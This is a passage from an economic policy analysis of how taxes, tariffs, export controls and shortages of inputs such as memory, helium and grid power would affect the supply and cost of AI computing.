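Sellers can absorb a tax only if they earn more than they need to keep producing. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter ending in October 2026, so making and delivering its products cost about 25 cents per dollar of sales. Research and other operating expenses took another 8 cents, which left $77.5 billion of operating income on revenue of $115.8 billion. A tax of 10 percent of what customers paid for its data center products would have cost $10.8 billion. If Nvidia had absorbed all of it, operating income would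 have fallen by 14 percent, but every chip would still have been well worth selling.

Part of this income is scarcity rent, which means that limited supply lets a supplier earn more than it needs to keep supplying. The rest comes from Nvidia's market power and its past research. The distinction matters because a dominant company with spare capacity might respond to a tax by raising its price and selling fewer chips, while a company already selling all it can get has less reason to do so.

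In a shortage, chip sellers do not always charge the highest price buyers would pay. They may instead keep the price lower and ration chips among good customers to retain them. A buyer's shadow price, the most it would pay for one more chip, is then above the market price. A tax smaller than the difference would not reduce how many chips buyers bought, as with companies waiting for grid power. It would reduce the buyers' gains rather than the seller's.

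### How quickly chip supply can respond

Chip supply can grow fast even if it barely responds to price in the short run. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, partly because it sold more chips. But chipmakers decided years ago how many factories would be running today, so a change in price this month has little effect on the number of chips available next month.

An AI chip needs a processor, memory, and packaging that joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. If one of these is short, making more of the others does not yield more finished chips. In the memory market, for example, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that shortages of components, packaging and testing capacity, and manufacturing capacity were all holding back supply for servers.

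Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, including a 12- to 18-month wait for equipment. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years. Nvidia is trying to secure more capacity in the meantime. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

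Over several years, a tax that suppliers absorb could discourage them from building factories, to an extent that depends on whose profits it reduces. If Nvidia accepts a lower margin but pays its manufacturers the same as before, they have the same reason to expand. If the tax reaches the manufacturers, they may still expand while prices are high, because even the price after tax is attractive. But a factory operates for many years, so its owner also has to consider prices after the shortage ends. Competition will then push them closer to the cost of production, leaving little excess profit to absorb the tax. A permanent tax would therefore make some new factories unprofitable, supply would grow more slowly, and buyers would pay more of the tax.

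A chip tax might therefore reduce computing only a little for the first year or two, and by more after that. A government that judged the tax by its first year could wrongly conclude that companies would build the same amount at any price.

### Electricity when chips are scarce

A shortage of chips also weakens the effect of a tax on electricity. In the earlier illustrative case (s = 0.07, σ = 0.1, η = 1.1), a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity cut output by about 0.8 percent when the prices of the other inputs stayed the same. Suppose instead that the quantity of the other inputs is fixed. Call these inputs "chips", and let c be the percentage change in their price.

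1. The unit cost of computing changes by (0.07 × 10) + 0.93c percent, or 0.7 + 0.93c.
2. Customers therefore buy 1.1 × (0.7 + 0.93c) percent less computing.
3. Electricity has become more expensive relative to chips, by 10 − c percent. Companies respond by using slightly more chips for each unit of computing, an increase of 0.07 × 0.1 × (10 − c) percent.
4. The number of chips in use cannot change, so the reduction in step 2 must equal the increase in step 3:

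1.1 × (0.7 + 0.93c) = 0.007 × (10 − c)

The solution is c = −0.68. Chips become 0.68 percent cheaper, which offsets nearly all of the increase in the power bill. Unit cost rises by only 0.07 percent, and output falls by about 0.07 percent, a tenth of the earlier figure.

For Epoch AI's data center, power would cost $59 million more a year, but the other inputs would cost about $54 million less. Output would still fall slightly, only because owners can substitute other inputs for power. For example, an owner might run chips a little more slowly to save power.

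When chip supply can respond to price, the fall in output for each 1 percent rise in the price of electricity is

sη(e + σ) / [e + η − s(η − σ)]

The table compares this with a 10 percent tax on chips. The electricity column treats all other inputs as a single input with the supply elasticity shown. The chip columns use a cost share of 0.6 and assume only chips are in short supply.

| Elasticity of supply | Buyers' share of a chip tax | Fall in output, 10% chip tax | Fall in output, electricity 10% dearer |
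|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 59% | 3.9% | 0.42% |
| 5 | 88% | 5.8% | 0.65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 6.6% | 0.77% |

A chip tax has far more effect than an electricity tax once chip supply can expand. While supply is completely fixed, neither tax has much effect, and the chip tax has less.

A tax on one input tends to fall on whoever owns the input in shortest supply, even if that is not the input being taxed. Suppose companies had plenty of chips but could not get enough grid connections. A company that already had a connection could charge more for the use of its site, and a tax on chips would come partly out of that extra income, which is called scarcity rent.

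### The memory price surge of 2025–26

Computers keep the data they are working on in memory called DRAM. A sharp rise in its price gives some evidence of how supply and demand respond. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip was $8.70 in October 2025. By September 2026 it was $48, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

The main cause of the memory shortage was demand from AI. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that supply data very quickly. AI agents also run partly on ordinary servers, which use the same kinds of memory as personal computers. By June 2026 the shortage had spread from high-bandwidth memory to virtually every category of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026).

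Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, which implies a supply elasticity of around 0.03. Because the surge came from higher demand, it is fairly good evidence that factories could produce hardly any more within a year, even when offered much more money.

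The memory makers earned the extra profits from the shortage. Samsung reported a record operating profit of about $80 billion for the quarter. But the shortage hurt its phone business, and its mobile and network division made a loss.

Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent. Evertiq reports that PC brands were putting less storage in mainstream models to save money, while phone makers were drawing on their inventories and buying only enough of some types of memory to stay on good terms with suppliers. Manufacturers gave priority to servers. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. That forecast is hard to reconcile with growing total shipments, unless it refers to the supply left for buyers without priority.

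AI companies kept spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. Memory and storage chips would account for 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

These shares imply that even if the cloud companies paid only twice the old price for memory, the equipment they bought in 2026 cost about 31 percent more than it would have at the old prices. A 25 percent tariff on servers would add about 15 percent to the cost of the modelled data center if buyers paid all of it. The rise in memory prices probably increased costs by more than such a tariff would, yet spending nearly doubled.

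But the cloud companies may still be getting less equipment than they want, even though they are spending more. If their 2025 capital spending is set at 100, TrendForce's projections put it at 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Subtracting memory and storage leaves 105 for everything else in 2026 and 95 in 2027. So the companies would spend 50 percent more in 2027 than in 2026 but have about 9 percent less for processors, buildings and power equipment. They too would be cutting back, though less visibly than the phone makers.

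Nvidia's forecasts suggest a less severe squeeze. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects its revenue to grow 75 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. The two forecasts overlap because the price of an Nvidia server includes its memory. Nvidia also has many customers besides the largest cloud companies. Even so, it is hard to see how both forecasts could be right if the cloud companies spent less on everything except memory.

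The increase in memory prices came mostly from outside the phone and PC industry, so falling phone and PC sales are some evidence of how those manufacturers respond to higher costs. AI companies caused much of the increase themselves by wanting more memory, so their growing purchases cannot show that they would ignore a tax. Data center construction on the PJM grid could not show this either, for the same reason.

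The surge shows that a general shortage of chips hurts frontier AI last. Phone and PC makers would probably lose more memory than AI companies if a government reduced the total supply. A tax only on memory used for AI would work differently. Manufacturers could sell to phone makers at a high price instead, so the supply available to AI could fall even if the total supply were almost fixed.

This alternative is likely to last some time. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further price increase of 8 to 31 percent over the year. A memory maker that absorbed a 25 percent tax on the $48 chip would still receive $38.40, more than four times the price in October 2025.

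### American tariffs on chips and servers

The United States already has a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips, but it exempts almost all chips used in American data centers. President Trump ordered the tariff on January 14, 2026, under Section 232, a law that lets presidents restrict imports for national security reasons. It took effect the next day. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), also exempts chips for research, startups and several other uses.

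Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that because of the exemption, importers paid hardly any of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion in those six months at the same prices and quantities.

The exemption may not last. The proclamation gave the Commerce Department until July 1 to report on the market for data center chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that nothing had been published by late August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360,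 *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The data center exemption was still under review on October 23.

A second set of tariffs, proposed under a law against unfair trade practices, is not in effect. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists draft rates of up to 15 percent for Taiwan, 20 percent for China and 35 percent for Vietnam. Comments close on January 5, 2027.

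The draft Section 301 tariff for Taiwan would exempt servers, processors, memory and networking equipment, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). Power supplies, batteries and fans shipped separately would be exempt only if they were for use in civil aircraft. The tariff would therefore apply to the cheap parts of a data center but not the expensive ones, which makes sense for a government that wants AI companies to keep building.

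*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues for keeping the exemption and extending it to smaller facilities. It estimates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on building data centers, and says this would put about $900 billion of planned American investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk.

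The 15.6 percent figure is close to what Epoch AI's cost shares imply if buyers pay the entire tariff. CCIA argues that tariffs would be especially harmful now because the inputs are in short supply. But sellers are most likely to absorb a tax during a shortage, at least if the tax applies everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues chose a middle value for their model, assuming that buyers would pay 60 percent of the tax.

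Sellers absorb less of a tariff when only one country imposes it, because they can send chips elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Suppose the country also buys 75 percent of new chips, the world supply is fixed, and buyers everywhere have the same elasticity of demand, 0.7. A 10 percent American tariff would then lower the price sellers receive by 7.5 percent. American buyers would pay 2.5 percent more and take 1.75 percent fewer chips. Buyers in other countries would pay 7.5 percent less and take 5.25 percent more, leaving the world total unchanged.

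CCIA may therefore be right that a tariff would reduce American construction, even during a shortage. But some of that investment would move elsewhere. Stan describes CCIA's earlier estimate of roughly $450 billion as covering capacity that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere. Only the cancellations and delays could reduce the world's compute, and they might not if other buyers took the chips.

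### A fee on sales to China

The existing tariff makes more sense as a charge on exports. It applies to chips that enter the United States but are not for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Importers who re-export goods can often get the tariff refunded, but the proclamation forbids this for these chips. Supply Chain Dive lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered, and *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026) links the tariff to a deal with Nvidia over chip sales.

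The 25 percent charge matters mainly for chips going to China. The American government had blocked sales of the H200 to Chinese companies, then decided to allow them. In principle, the charge lets China buy computing power while the United States takes part of the proceeds.

Nvidia would have little reason to absorb this charge while chips were scarce. If it could use the same manufacturing capacity for customers exempt from the charge, it would sell to China only when Chinese buyers paid enough extra to cover it. A tax on one group of buyers therefore falls mostly on them when sellers have other customers, even if total supply is fixed.

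So far there may have been almost no sales to tax. The Chinese government requires companies to get approval before buying H200s. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold none under the new policy by spring 2026. In November, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from selling data center computing products to China in its forecast for the following quarter.

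### What export controls do to the supply of compute

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls have grown to cover high-bandwidth memory, chip design software and some chemicals. The decision to allow H200 sales relaxed the chip controls, but the restrictions on manufacturing equipment still limit what Chinese factories can produce.

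Export controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment affect the world's supply of compute differently. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip to China during a shortage, it sells the chip to someone else, and the world has as much compute as before. American developers may even get more. Restrictions on equipment prevent Chinese factories from adding to the world's supply, so they can reduce the total. A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere would need equipment controls, applied much more widely.

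Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the possible scale. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. If China had received a tenth of the products behind that revenue, it would have gained about 0.36 gigawatts of computing capacity at Epoch AI's rate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt. At that pace, it would gain about 1.4 gigawatts in a year, or three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The tenth is an illustration, and China's share could have been much larger or smaller.

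The net loss would be smaller because Chinese companies have other ways to get compute or do without it:

- Smugglers can bring in chips that Nvidia may not sell directly. Buyers pay extra for the risk and may get no technical support. Large clusters are also harder to hide than small shipments.
- A Chinese company can rent chips in another country, provided the rules restrict only where the chips go and not who uses them. It then competes with other renters for the same limited supply, and a foreign government could end its access.
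- Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This lets them copy some of its abilities with much less compute than its original developer needed.
- Chinese manufacturers can make their own chips. Graylin puts domestic alternatives one to two generations behind the most advanced Western products, although developers have already trained some models on them.

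Smuggling and foreign rental take compute from other users. Distillation can narrow the gap between Chinese and American models, but it depends on someone else having built the stronger model. Of the four, only domestic chip production adds to the world's supply of compute, and restrictions on manufacturing equipment are meant to slow it.

The Chinese government has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips and pushed leading developers to adapt their models to run on domestic chips. This probably leaves Chinese companies with less computing power now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. It also makes American policy harder to evaluate, because a chip that China declined to buy does not count as computing power lost to American controls.

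### Two readings of Chinese progress

Graylin argues that denying chips to China has failed to preserve a large American lead. He reports that the gap between the two countries' best models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, shrank to two or three months while the controls tightened. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. He also thinks the controls sped up Chinese chip development and encouraged more efficient methods, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

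The narrowing gap is good evidence that restricted access to chips did not keep Chinese developers far behind the frontier. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have closed sooner without them. The OpenRouter ranking is even weaker evidence about the frontier, because many users there choose cheaper, less capable models. Graylin himself attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to their low prices.

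The opposite reading is that the controls left China with less compute and delayed its developers, even though they still made rapid progress. Graylin partly agrees, writing that restrictions on Chinese chipmakers have had a "near-term effect in limiting their capabilities." The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute, so China must have less than a third as much as the United States, unless public data omit much of its capacity. Controls are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since American companies have also spent far more on data centers.

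DeepSeek's efficiency shows that clever engineering can partly replace chips. But if the controls led DeepSeek to work harder on efficiency, as Graylin believes, they must have made compute scarcer. With more chips, its researchers could have used the same methods and perhaps built a better model.

The role of distillation is also disputed. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, we can infer little from a gap of a few months about how fast they could advance alone. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of their progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and developers everywhere distill models. The number of papers shows that China can do original research, but not how much a particular model depends on distillation.

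The controls probably reduced China's compute substantially but delayed its models by less than the loss of compute alone would suggest. The evidence does not support a precise estimate of the delay. The effect on the worldwide frontier is even less certain, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods and release many of their models openly. Graylin expects American companies to adopt most of these advances quickly. If scarcity leads Chinese developers to find methods that developers with far more chips can also use, controls that slow China could speed up frontier AI elsewhere.

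## Cheap inputs with no ready substitute

Chip factories spend little on helium, but they cannot make chips without it. A government that wanted to slow AI might therefore restrict a cheap material instead of taxing an expensive one. Wars and export bans have cut off several such materials since 2010, which provides some evidence of how well this would work.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when one industry becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by the percentage loss in productivity multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), one technology accounts for a fifth of an economy's spending, so a 10 percent loss in its productivity lowers total output by 2 percent. The same rule applies to a small cut in the supply of an input.

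Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, points out that the rule holds in perfectly competitive markets, however complicated the supply chains are. Buyers keep buying an input until the last unit is worth only what it costs. If one unit disappears, they give up their least valuable use of it, so the price measures their loss. Losing a little of a cheap input therefore does little economic damage, even if the economy could not function without any of it.

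The rule can fail badly when the cut is large. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity production with Walmart. Each has sales equal to about 4 percent of American GDP, so the rule implies that losing half of either would reduce GDP by 2 percent. But Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere, while losing half the country's electricity would force many factories and offices to close.

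When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises so much that users spend a larger share of their income on it, so each further cut in supply does more damage than the last. World spending on oil rose from 2 percent of GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, and Baqaee calculates that a disruption of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.23 percent if they ignore the rise in oil's share.

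Baqaee and Farhi find the opposite for individual firms. Firms in the same industry make similar products, so when one fails, its customers can usually switch to another. By the same reasoning, denying electricity to one AI company would slow the industry less than the company's size suggests, because its rivals could take over its customers and perhaps its chips.

### How a cheap input comes to limit output

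Suppose a factory has 100 machines, and each needs one cylinder of gas a day to make a product that sells for $100. For each product, the gas costs $1 and everything else costs $99. If the factory can get only 90 cylinders a day, ten machines stand idle. The owner has already paid for the machines, workers and other materials, so an extra cylinder would bring in another $100, and the owner would pay up to that much for it.

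The gas's shadow price has risen a hundredfold. If suppliers could charge that much, gas would go from 1 percent of the product's price to all of it, and the supply of gas alone would determine how much the factory made. A 10 percent cut in gas reduces output by 10 percent, a hundred times the 0.1 percent that Hulten's rule would predict from the original share.

The result changes greatly if producers have even a little flexibility. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, consider an input with a 1 percent share whose supply falls by 20 percent. In fixed proportions, output also falls by 20 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05, it falls by 2.7 percent. Their formula, for an input with an initial cost share s of which a fraction g remains, gives output relative to its old level as

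[s × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table applies it to cuts of other sizes, holding the quantity of all other inputs fixed. The last column assumes the input's price rises to its shadow price.

| Cut in an input with a 1% share | Fall in output by Hulten's rule | Fall in fixed proportions | Fall if σ = 0.05 | Input's new share if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% | 7% |
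| 20% | 0.2% | 20% | 2.7% | 41% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 30% | 11% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50% | 36% | Almost 100% |

If producers have slight flexibility in how much of an input they use, losing the first 10 percent of it barely affects their output. By the time they have lost 30 percent, they have almost run out of ways to economize, and each further 1 percent cut reduces output by nearly 1 percent. A restriction can therefore look harmless for some time and then become severe quite suddenly.

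The same formula applies to data centers. With the earlier illustrative values for electricity (a 7 percent share and a σ of 0.1), it implies that computing would fall by about 10 percent if data centers lost 30 percent of their power and kept all their chips. An extra kilowatt-hour would then be worth about 12 times its old price, or roughly a dollar. No electricity tax now before Congress comes close to raising the price that much.

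### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia. In March the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues forecast that losing all Russian gas would cost Germany 1 to 3 percent of GDP in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy.

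Russia reduced its deliveries in June and stopped direct pipeline flows at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann compared the original forecast with the outcome, though Moll and Schularick had worked on that forecast and so were partly judging their own work. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Germany also cut its consumption by about 20 percent and put more gas into storage than usual.

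German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, but shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Gas's share of national spending rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. Germans were using a fifth less gas, so its average price must have risen roughly fivefold.

For a moderately large cut, Bachmann and colleagues estimated the loss by multiplying the cut by the average of the input's share of national spending before and after. That average is 2.5 percent for gas, so losing 20 percent of the gas would cost about 0.5 percent of national spending. The true cost was probably higher, because expensive energy leaves people with less to spend on other things. Moll and colleagues consider the omission of this effect the biggest gap in the original analysis. Other economists put the first-year loss at about 4 percent of GDP, which is still well below the most alarming forecasts.

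Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by nearly 20 percent, while output in other industries fell only slightly. BASF, for example, made much less ammonia in Germany and got it from its foreign plants and other suppliers instead. Many managers were right that their own equipment could not run without gas, but their customers could import the products that took the most gas to make.

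The price increase encouraged companies and households to save gas. German policy preserved that incentive by basing payments to households on their past gas use, so anyone who saved a unit still avoided its full price. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023) argues that such policy was essential to the result, and that governments often do worse. Germany also had time to prepare, but Moll and colleagues calculate that gas storage would still have been about a quarter full at the end of the winter if Russian deliveries had stopped in March.

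### Rare earths, neon, gallium and germanium

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, especially in strong magnets. In 2010 China mined more than 90 percent of the world's supply. It cut its export quotas by about 40 percent that year, and shipments to Japan largely stopped for around two months during a territorial dispute. By the summer of 2011, some rare earths cost about ten times as much as before.

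Japanese manufacturing did not collapse. Companies used up stocks and redesigned magnets to need less of the scarcest metals, while mines opened or reopened in Australia and California. Prices fell steeply within about a year of their peak. The owner of the Californian mine later went bankrupt, and China kept most of the market.

A second round of Chinese controls, in April 2025, had a quicker effect on production. Exporters needed licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contained them. Within weeks, Ford and Suzuki paused production of some cars because they could not get parts. The magnets make up a tiny part of a car's price, so this is an example of a cheap input stopping production of an expensive product. But the stoppages were short and partial, and they eased as China issued more licences.

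Neon is a closer comparison for AI, because chip-makers need it for the lasers that print circuits. Two Ukrainian companies purified roughly half of the neon that chip-makers used, and both stopped work after Russia's 2022 invasion. Spot prices in China had already quadrupled by then, and they rose much further before falling back over the following year. No major chip-maker closed its factories for lack of neon. Many had found other suppliers or built up stocks after an earlier price spike in 2014. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI economy runs on helium*, reports that the shock also led chip-makers to invest in recycling.

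China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023, and it banned sales of both to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025. Prices outside China had roughly doubled by the end of 2024. Buyers turned to stockpiles, recycled metal and other suppliers, and there were no widely reported closures of chip factories. This is weak evidence about AI processors, because they are silicon chips. Gallium matters more for radio chips and for lasers that send data between servers, while germanium is used in optical fibre and infrared equipment.

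### The helium shock of 2026

Helium is a by-product of natural gas. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply until March 2026, when Iranian strikes halted production there and the Strait of Hormuz closed. Chip-makers use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks in their equipment. A physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon could replace helium in some of these uses but might cost 10,000 times as much.

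Spot prices for helium doubled within weeks, according to Zawya. However, spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market, because most buyers have long-term contracts (Fortune, 2026). Prices rose less for other buyers. University of Washington's *Global Helium Shortage* lists a temporary 20 percent increase from the supplier Linde, and *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%* (Chiang, 2026) describes a larger one in Japan from July.

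*Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) warned on June 9 that East Asian chip factories had almost used up their emergency stocks of helium and would have to ration it within 90 days. But two weeks later, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) reported that factories were still running normally. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, expected no significant effect.

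In November, with about 30 percent of the world's supply still cut off, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting its plants. Polar Semiconductor, an American chip-maker, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Chip-makers have an interest in reassuring customers, and a loss of 1 or 2 percent of output would be hard to notice during a general chip shortage, though a loss of 10 or 20 percent would be much harder to hide.

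The helium market had a small surplus before the war, and suppliers had stored large amounts underground. Linde's cavern in Texas can hold nearly half the world's annual consumption. Factories could not have kept such reserves themselves, because liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in its containers.

Chip-makers also found new suppliers quickly. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

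Recycling helped less with helium than it had with neon, because some uses, such as leak detection, leave almost no gas to recover. Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Russia imposed export controls in April. China temporarily stopped its exports in July. *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets this as a sign that China expected the shortage to last.

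### Why chip-makers are the last to go without

Chip-makers use about a quarter of the world's helium. Health Policy Watch puts the helium market at about $6 billion a year, so their share costs roughly $1.5 billion. If the price doubled, the extra cost for a year would equal about 2 percent of Nvidia's operating income in its latest quarter. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the rating agency Moody's told Petroni and Orru that chip companies have "margins that allow them to outbid nearly all other users".

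A party balloon shop cannot do this, because helium is a much larger part of its costs and most customers would probably buy something else if balloons became much more expensive. The shop's lost sales would leave more helium for chips. In the same way, phone makers lost memory chips before AI companies did.

Suppliers also favour important customers when they ration. A helium consultant told Zawya that rockets and hospital scanners would probably get all the helium they needed and chip-makers 95 percent, with deeper cuts for welders, divers and balloon sellers. University laboratories are often low priority too. UConn told researchers in *Helium Shortage* (2026) that its supplier would review every order and give priority to healthcare and other industries. Harvard (2022) described laboratories going short of helium in an earlier shortage.

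By a rough calculation, world helium supply would have to fall by about three-quarters before chip-makers could no longer get what they need by outbidding other buyers, and it would have to stay that low until the stored helium ran out. The world used about 170 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 and could supply 184 million, of which about 63 million came from Qatar. Without Qatar, about 121 million would remain, almost three times what chip-makers need. If they bought all they wanted, everyone else would have to use 38 percent less.

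This protection is weaker when there are few other users to outbid. Chip-makers use most of the world's purified neon, so a long neon shortage would affect them sooner than an equally severe helium shortage. They avoided the worst in 2022 mainly because of stocks, recycling and new suppliers. In 2025, the car makers had too few magnets in stock and could not find other suppliers in time, and offering more money did little to help while exporters were waiting for licences.

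### Restricting a material for AI alone

A general cut in a material as widely used as helium would therefore harm hospitals, laboratories and small businesses long before it slowed AI. A government could try to avoid this by rationing the material, guaranteeing hospitals their supply and giving chip-makers less. It would also have to stop chip-makers from buying other users' shares. Flexible prices and trade, which protected the German economy, would undermine this policy.

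Such rationing is possible in principle, since a few large gas companies already decide how much helium each customer gets in a shortage. But chip factories also make chips for cars, phones and medical equipment. A manager short of helium would prioritize the most profitable products, which are now often AI chips. Kara expected chip-makers to do this. Rationing helium to the whole chip industry could therefore reduce the supply of ordinary chips first, just as a general cut in helium would harm balloon sellers first.

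To target AI by restricting helium, the government would need to know how much helium went into AI chips and enforce a separate limit on that use. If it could inspect factories that closely, it could limit the number of AI chips directly. This would be simpler, and chip-makers could not get around it by recycling helium or finding another supplier.

The country imposing the restriction also needs to control most of the supply. The United States is the largest producer of helium, and after Qatar's exports stopped, it became the main source for the Asian factories that make most advanced chips. If it had then banned exports, those factories might have faced a real shortage once their stocks ran out. But the ban would also have hurt hospitals and other industries in allied countries, and American AI companies depend on the same factories.

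A threat to cut off a material also becomes less effective over time. Buyers who fear another shortage build up stocks, sign contracts with more suppliers and design equipment that needs less of it. Chip-makers did this with neon after 2014. A government could perhaps cause one serious interruption, but the next would probably be weaker.

Electricity is easier to ration by user than helium. A large data center has its own meter and usually needs a new grid connection, so a government can refuse it power without cutting off other users. The government would still have to stop the owner from generating power on site or building elsewhere.

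## Limits on building: permits, grid connections and relocation

When a government refuses to let a company build a data center or connect it to the grid, the official prices of land and power don't change, but the company cannot buy at those prices. How much the refusal costs the company depends on what the data center would have earned and whether the company can find another site or source of power.

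### What a permit is worth

On the scale of the earlier land example, a 100-megawatt site would cover 100 acres, worth $25 million. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a one-year delay loses $543 million. The permit's shadow price, the most the owner would pay to start a year earlier, is therefore $5.4 million an acre, more than twenty times the price of the land.

The shadow price is much lower if the company has an alternative. Suppose the same site has its building permit but no grid connection, and the owner can run it on gas at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gas would cost about $47 million a year more than grid power, so the owner would pay at most that much to connect a year sooner. Losing access to the grid therefore costs a company with its own turbines less than a tenth of what it costs a company that has to wait.

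The government collects the revenue from a tax, but the extra profit created by limiting supply goes to whoever already has a permit or grid connection. A moratorium on new data centers therefore partly benefits the owners of existing ones, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government could capture that profit for the public by auctioning a fixed number of permits.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who does not know firms' costs should set a price or a quantity. A tax fixes what firms pay for each extra unit but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman showed that a tax is better if the harm from each extra unit stays about the same while the cost of cutting back rises steeply, and a cap is better if the harm rises more steeply than the cost.

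Carbon emissions from data centers suit a tax, because each additional ton does about as much harm as the last. People who fear that AI will become dangerous beyond some level of ability have a better case for a cap than for a tax. To cut computing by 10 percent, a government would have to raise the cost of computing by about 9 percent if the elasticity of demand were 1.1, and by about 33 percent if it were 0.3. A tax on electricity alone would have to be roughly 11 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first case and 40 cents in the second. A cap on computing would avoid having to guess the elasticity. A cap on buildings would limit computing less tightly, because companies can put better chips in the buildings they have.

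### Queues, transformers and electricians

American data center developers already face long waits for power, even where no law imposes them. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* reports that in August 2026 roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed data centers still had no power secured, while 183 gigawatts were covered by construction or supply agreements with utilities. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly six gigawatts came online in 2025. Most of the 600 gigawatts will probably never be built, but every speculative application lengthens the queue for grid connections.

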